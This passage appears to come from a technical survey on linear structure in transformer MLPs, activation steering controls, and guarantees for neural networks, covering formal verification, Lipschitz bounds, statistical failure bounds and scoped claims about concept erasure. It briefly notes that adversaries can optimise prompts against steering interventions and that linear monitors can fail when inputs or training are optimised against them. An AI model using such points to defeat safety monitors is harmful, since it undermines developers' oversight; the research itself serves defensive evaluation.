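Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted the best linear map (plus a constant) from each MLP's input to its output in three small models. The map's share of variance explained on held-out text ranged from 0.22 to 0.996, with both extremes in GPT-2. For the second MLP, the share was 0.95 in GPT-2 but 0.45 in Pythia-160M. These two models have the same width, depth and activation function, so the difference must come from training or other details of the design. Each model's pattern across layers was nearly the same on Wikipedia articles, a novel and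 a book of puzzles.

A linear map can explain most of the variance in an MLP's output and still approximate the MLP poorly. In GPT-2's most linear MLP, one output direction accounts for almost all the variance, and the map explained only 0.16 of the variance of the median output coordinate. In llama-160m, the map explained 0.96 of the variance in the first MLP, but replacing the MLP with it raised perplexity from 41 to about 117. Some MLPs also have low scores. In TinyLlama, a larger model with 1.1 billion parameters, the map explained only 0.04 to 0.07 of the variance in two MLPs.

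Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced one MLP at a time in six models. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase ranged from 1.9% in the best layer to 513% in the first.

The need for nonlinearity also depended on the context. At one layer of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh listed 221 tokens for which the linear map did clearly worse than the MLP. A second sample of Wikipedia articles contained 149 of these tokens. The linear map still did clearly worse for only 47 of them, and it did better than the MLP for 40.

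*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) compares a layer's Jacobians at different inputs. If the Jacobians are similar, a small shift in activations has similar effects on all of those inputs. In Gemma 2 2B, the paper measures how well the most amplified directions agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement reached about 0.8 in early and late layers, but in the middle layers it was around 0.5 even for prompts about the same concept. Developers often steer in the middle layers, so the shift has to pass through some of the layers where agreement is weakest.

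Near-linearity therefore explains some of the success of small shifts, especially late in the network. It gives less reason to expect large shifts to work, because the responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured were linear within the natural range but levelled off outside it.

### Imprecise directions

A developer may not need to find the exact steering direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if J is the Jacobian of the output and Ju = 0, adding u to a steering vector v doesn't change the output to first order, because J(v + u) = Jv. When they steered two models towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, adding random vectors orthogonal to v changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average.

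This is consistent with steering vectors working despite containing much irrelevant content, but the test may have been too easy. The added vectors had length one, which is a small change if v is much longer. Two steered outputs can also score alike because neither vector had much effect. That could explain the most surprising result, in which two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 gave similar scores.

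If many vectors do work equally well, a successful intervention does not show that the network itself represents the behaviour along the chosen direction.

### Looking for linear features with linear tools

The forum post *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* lists more than a dozen successes of linear methods, such as probing, model merging and concept removal. It also raises a serious objection to its own argument, that people may only be able to recognise linear features. One commenter adds that machine-learning researchers know linear algebra especially well and may use it because the alternatives look too hard.

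*Representation biases* (2025) gives reasons to take this selection effect seriously. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and these features tend to dominate their representations. Also, the natural ways of representing a linear feature are all equivalent up to a linear transformation, whereas a nonlinear feature can take several forms. A linear analysis can therefore make a network look more linear than its computation is.

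If steering along one direction changes a model's refusals, that effect is real however the researchers found the direction. But selective reporting distorts estimates of how often the method will work on other behaviours. Suppose researchers try 50 behaviours, succeed with ten and publish only those. Every published result is correct, but a reader who expects similar success elsewhere will be wrong four times out of five. Studies such as Braun's, which report results for a whole collection of behaviours, avoid much of this problem.

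### Controls that separate the explanations

An intervention can also succeed for reasons unrelated to its direction. Different controls test different alternatives.

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random direction of the same length | Any disturbance of that size would work |
| Direction for another task, or from shuffled labels | Any direction built in this way would work |
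| The same method without its projection | Another ingredient does the work |
| New wordings, answer labels and tasks | The effect depends on the format of the original prompts |
| Tests of other abilities | The intervention changes much more than the target behaviour |

A random direction alone is a weak control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task with other vectors of equal length. In Llama, the intended task's vector had an effect of 0.82, and the four others had effects of at most 0.09. In Qwen, the intended task's vector had an effect of 0.54, well above the 0.18 of a random one, but three other structured vectors had effects between 0.61 and 0.67, so the effect was not specific to the intended task.

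Testing a method without its projection can completely change the explanation of its results. For example, Yang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit worked almost as well without the projection.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows why new contexts matter. The researchers built steering vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters. A vector towards "expected" should now favour whichever letter has that meaning, but one that had captured only the letter would still favour C.

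With the original labels, the vectors raised the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to its alternative by 4.63, averaged over four models and adjusted for the effect of random vectors. Under the five other assignments, the shift towards the original letter was 3.00 to 4.13, while the shift towards the intended meaning was between −0.97 and 2.18. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect. On another dataset of moral judgements, however, the vectors mostly shifted answers towards the intended meaning. Testing only the original format could not have distinguished the effect of the letter from the effect of the meaning.

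Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, combined several of these controls on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. Raj chose each steering strength on one set of questions, allowing a loss of at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three general benchmarks, then tested it unchanged on new questions.

The effects on behaviour transferred well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets. They were also much larger than the effects of random vectors of equal length, vectors from shuffled labels, and vectors that disturbed the output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. This is good evidence that the learned directions mattered.

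The limits on side effects carried over less well. With a limit of 1 point, only 37.5% of the interventions both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did. Some of the failures at 1 point may be sampling error, because Raj required the lower confidence bound to stay within the limit. If steering corrects 2.5% of the answers on a 1,172-question benchmark and makes another 2.5% wrong, accuracy doesn't change, but the lower bound on the change is more than a point below zero.

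Interventions that passed could still damage abilities outside the three benchmarks, and their effects on multiple-choice questions did not always extend to free-form answers. The angle between two behaviours' directions only modestly predicted how much steering one behaviour would change the other.

### From tested inputs to all inputs

Suppose a steered model refuses all 500 harmful requests in a test. If the requests are a random sample from some source, the failure rate on that source is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. This is useful evidence, but a model that fails on one request in 1,000 would pass the test 61% of the time, and someone who sent it 1,000 requests from the same source would have a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. The calculation doesn't apply to requests from other sources, such as those an attacker has optimised against the intervention.

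A linear map's outputs on 4,096 linearly independent inputs determine its output on every other input in a 4,096-dimensional space. Without further assumptions, no number of tests is guaranteed to do this for a nonlinear network. For example, ReLU(x − 1) is zero for every x up to 1, so a developer who tests only those values won't discover that it is 1 at x = 2.

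## Guarantees that nonlinear networks can support

A proof can sometimes cover every input when testing cannot. For example, ReLU(x − 1) is at most 1 for every x between 0 and 2, because x − 1 never exceeds 1 in that range. Proofs like this extend to whole networks, but the computation they require grows quickly with network size, so only weaker guarantees are feasible for the largest models.

### Proofs about every input in a set

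*Formal verification* proves that a network's output has a property for every input in a specified set. For example, it can prove that a classifier gives the same label to every image that differs slightly from a given photo. The usual method is *bound propagation*, which calculates a range for each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it.

Suppose x lies between −1 and 3, the network outputs y = ReLU(x) − x, and the developer wants to prove that y is never negative. The simplest method tracks only the interval that each term lies in. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 3, and −x lies between −3 and 1, so y lies between −3 and 4. This bound is correct but doesn't prove the property, because it allows x = 3 and ReLU(x) = 0 at the same time.

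A tighter method, CROWN, encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. If x ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

    λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. Here the upper line is 0.75x + 0.75, so y is at most 0.75 − 0.25x, which never exceeds 1. With λ = 1, y is at least x − x = 0, which proves the property. With λ = 0, the lower bound would still be −3, so newer versions optimise the slope for each neuron.

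In larger networks, even the best slopes can fail to settle whether the property holds. A *complete* verifier then splits the problem into cases. For x ≥ 0, y is zero, and for x < 0, y is −x, which is positive. Each case is linear, but n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) notes that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so complete verifiers rely on a search that takes exponential time in the worst case.

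Interval bounds also deteriorate quickly with depth. In tests on digit classifiers, intervals replaced linear bounds in some middle layers so that two GPUs could share the work. The final bounds moved by about 5 in a four-layer network and by nearly 800 in a six-layer one. Another way of dividing the work left the bounds unchanged but reduced peak memory by only 34–39%. Memory is a major practical limit because the fast verifiers normally have to fit the weights and bounds on a single GPU.

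### The scale reached by 2026

The best evidence of scale comes from an annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmarks include one from 2022 that uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some tasks in this benchmark allow only one pixel to change, while others allow every pixel to change.

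The competition's vision transformers are far smaller, with two or three layers and three attention heads per layer. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear once training ends. Each task is to determine whether the label stays the same when every pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

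Even moderately sized networks are still hard to verify. One convolutional network, trained to be easy to verify, classified 83.5% of small images correctly, but its certified accuracy was 66.0%. Certified accuracy counts only images whose label is proven to stay correct under every change of up to 2/255. Across six such networks, the leading verifier left 2,994 of 60,000 tasks undecided after 1,000 seconds per task.

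Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner did so once, and an early prototype did so 955 times. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that other software can check.

### Networks built to be verifiable

*SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) avoids having to verify most of the network. A large network computes a vector z, the design clips each entry of z to a range set by two simple auxiliary models, and a linear layer computes the output from the clipped vector. For example, if z₁ is clipped to between 0 and 2 and z₂ to between 0 and 1, then the output 3z₁ − z₂ lies between −1 and 6, whatever the large network computes.

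This works because only a linear map follows the clipping, unlike a projection in the middle of a transformer.

After each training step, the algorithm searches the permitted ranges for a violation of the property and makes a small change to the output layer to correct it. At the end of training, it repeats the search and correction until it finds no more violations. The check can reject a safe network, because the large network may never produce the vector that causes the violation, but it can't accept an unsafe one (apart from rounding errors, which Francobaldi and Lombardi leave to future work).

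SMLE was tested on small regression, forecasting and labelling tasks. The required properties included a limit on how much consecutive forecasts could differ. Every network trained with SMLE provably satisfied its property, usually with accuracy close to that of the alternatives. In the worst cases, an ordinary network trained on corrected data violated the property on more than half of the test examples. Correcting each output at run time also guaranteed the property, but on the hardest labelling tasks this was up to about 8,000 times slower than running the ordinary network. SMLE was about twice as slow as the ordinary network.

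A developer could limit a language model's token scores in this way. But SMLE needs the property written in a form that a solver can handle, such as a linear inequality, and nobody knows how to write "gives no help with building a bomb" in that form.

### Specifying the inputs for language

The set of inputs is also hard to specify for language. A slightly altered image is still an image, but most points near a sentence's embedding (the vector that represents it) don't correspond to any sentence. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) discusses a chatbot that must disclose that it is not human, so its classifier has to recognise the question "Are you a robot?" however the user phrases it.

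A small region around a known question is easy to verify but contains few other phrasings, and enlarging it to include more makes it harder to verify. Casadio and colleagues produced regions that contained more phrasings and were easier to verify by drawing a box around each sentence and its automatically generated variations.

A box can also contain embeddings of sentences that don't belong there. A language model prompted to rephrase a question about whether the chatbot was human produced one about whether the chatbot enjoyed conversation. If that question's embedding lies inside the box, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

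The competition includes a benchmark built with this method. Its networks have 128 hidden neurons, and its boxes lie in a 30-dimensional embedding space. The proof does not cover the separate language model that computes the embeddings, so a harmless-looking change of wording could still move a sentence out of the box.

### One prompt and all its responses

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to a single fixed prompt has a chosen property, so it does not require specifying a set of inputs. The method builds a tree of possible responses by always extending the most probable unfinished one, and uses a fixed program to check each finished response.

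Suppose the finished responses that pass the check have a total probability of 0.70, those that fail have 0.12, and the unfinished ones have 0.18. Then the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.70 and 0.88. These bounds are valid no matter when the search stops. The method uses only the model's output probabilities, so it requires no analysis of the network's layers.

The method scaled to models with up to 70 billion parameters and took about two minutes per prompt, for responses of at most 32 tokens. A prompt counted as safe if the probability of an acceptable response was at least 0.9, and as risky otherwise. On 300 adversarial prompts designed to elicit toxic text, the method certified Llama 3.3 70B as risky on 279 and safe on one, and left 20 undecided. It certified Qwen3 4B as risky on 54 and safe on 142.

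"Safe" here allows a 10% chance of a toxic response, and a response counts as toxic only if one particular classifier flags it. The number of possible responses also grows rapidly with length, so extending the guarantee to answers of several pages would be very hard.

### Lipschitz bounds

A *Lipschitz constant* L limits how much a function can amplify a change in its input:

    ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

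A Lipschitz bound holds for every pair of inputs in a region, or for all inputs if the constant is global. It limits how far an intervention can move the original output, but doesn't determine whether that output was safe.

The constants of successive layers multiply. If each of 20 layers has a constant of 1.5, the product is about 3,325. A perturbation of length 0.01 is then guaranteed only to change the output by at most about 33, which is useless if a change of 1 is enough to reverse the answer.

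The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is often far larger than the network's own constant because different layers amplify different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1.

Local bounds can be tighter than global ones because many ReLUs cannot switch on or off within a small region. If a neuron's input stays between 0.5 and 1.5, its slope is always 1, and if it stays between −2 and −1, its slope is always 0. Only neurons whose input range includes zero need a worst-case assumption. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) calculates these ranges layer by layer and uses them to tighten the bound for the whole network.

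In one experiment, a random 30-layer network had a product bound of 30.7 billion, while the gradient at the chosen input had a norm of 0.0015. As the region around that input shrank, the local bounds fell by many orders of magnitude and approached the gradient's norm.

If the top class leads by a margin m and the bound L holds throughout the region, no change shorter than m/(√2 L) within that region can alter the label. With a margin of 3 and L = 10, this radius is about 0.21. For a trained digit classifier with three hidden layers, local bounds gave an average certified radius 6.14 times that of the product bound. This gain is useful, but it is much smaller than the enormous improvement on the random network, which suggests that improvements that large are unusual.

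Finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but the computation needed for these upper bounds grows only linearly with depth. The tests used plain feedforward networks without attention, with up to 70 layers of about 100 neurons each. Attention and many MLPs multiply activations together, and a product such as h₁h₂ has no finite global Lipschitz constant because its slope grows with h₁ and h₂.

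Local bounds are more useful for small steering vectors than for ablation. To cover an ablation, the region must contain the activation both before and after the change. An ablation that changes (3, 4) to (0, 4) moves the activation a distance of 3. In a region that large, many neurons may switch on or off, and the local bound may be little better than the global one.

### Statistical bounds on failure rates

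A statistical guarantee treats the whole system as a black box. If the failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n, so 3,000 trials without a failure give a bound of about 0.1%. One failure would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The method requires n runs of the model, whatever the model's size, so it also works for models that the tester can reach only through an API. Rarer failures take more runs to rule out, and showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

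Testers can easily mistake related prompts for independent ones. Suppose the 3,000 prompts are 100 variations on each of 30 templates, and all the variations on a template succeed or fail together. There are then only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 9.5%. Even with 3,000 independent prompts, a grader that detects only 80% of failures raises the bound on the true failure rate to 0.125%.

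Wadhwa and colleagues combine this approach with their bounds for single prompts. They drew 300 prompts at random from a large set of requests combined with adversarial instructions, certified each one, and calculated a confidence interval for the share of risky prompts in the whole set. In a test of whether models leaked private email addresses, a prompt counted as risky if the model leaked an address with a probability of more than 10%. For each of the five models, at least 42% of the set was risky, with 95% confidence.

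### Scoped linear guarantees

The linear methods in earlier sections can also support accurate guarantees if the developer states the site, the data, the class of predictors, the tolerance and the measured leakage. Applying these methods to large models takes little compute, and Belrose and colleagues used LEACE at every layer of a 30-billion-parameter model.

Suppose a developer applies LEACE after layer 12 and announces, "We have removed knowledge of weapons from the model." A scoped version might look like this (the numbers are invented):

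| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Site | Output of layer 12, last token of the prompt, in one released version of the model |
| Data | One million English prompts, half of them about weapons; tested on new prompts from the same source |
| Predictor class | Linear probes trained at that site |
| Tolerance | AUROC of at most 0.55 |
| Measured leakage | Linear probe at the site: 0.53. Nonlinear probe at the site: 0.95. Linear probe after layer 20: 0.90 |

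The tolerance is above 0.5 to allow for the sampling error that He and colleagues estimated. The guarantee does not cover the last two measurements, but the developer should report them because they show that the model can still distinguish prompts about weapons from other prompts.

The scoped claim no longer covers what information the model contains or how it will answer. A developer who wants to make a claim about the model's answers has to test them, for example with 3,000 independently drawn requests for help with weapons.

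The same format works for other methods. For a null-space edit, the data are the protected keys, and the leakage is the change in outputs after all the edits, both for those keys and for keys outside the sample. For a nonlinear eraser, the developer should name the strongest probes tested.

### Distribution shift, further training and adversaries

| Guarantee | New kinds of input | Further training | Adversary |
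|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Holds within the specified set | Usually needs a new proof | Holds for every attack within the set |
| Local Lipschitz bound | Needs a new calculation outside the region | Needs a new calculation | Holds for every change within the region |
| Statistical bound | Holds only for the sampled distribution | Needs a new sample | Does not hold |
| Scoped linear guarantee | Needs a new measurement | Needs a new measurement | Holds only for the stated predictors, site and data |

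SMLE is a partial exception because its guarantee can survive further training. The proof depends only on the clipping ranges and the output layer, so a developer can freeze those and retrain the large network. Someone who has the weights can still remove the guarantee by deleting the clipping step.

A statistical bound can still limit the failure rate after a limited change in the distribution of prompts. If no prompt becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the tested distribution, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, for example from 0.1% to 1%. An adversary can exceed this limit by finding one prompt that reliably causes a failure and sending it every time. The failure rate on those requests is then 100%, even though the original bound was correct.

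A scoped linear guarantee can stop holding when the prompts change or someone fine-tunes the model. Linear monitors can also fail when someone optimises inputs or training against them. The developer should therefore repeat the leakage measurements after every update, using prompts from people trying to defeat the method.
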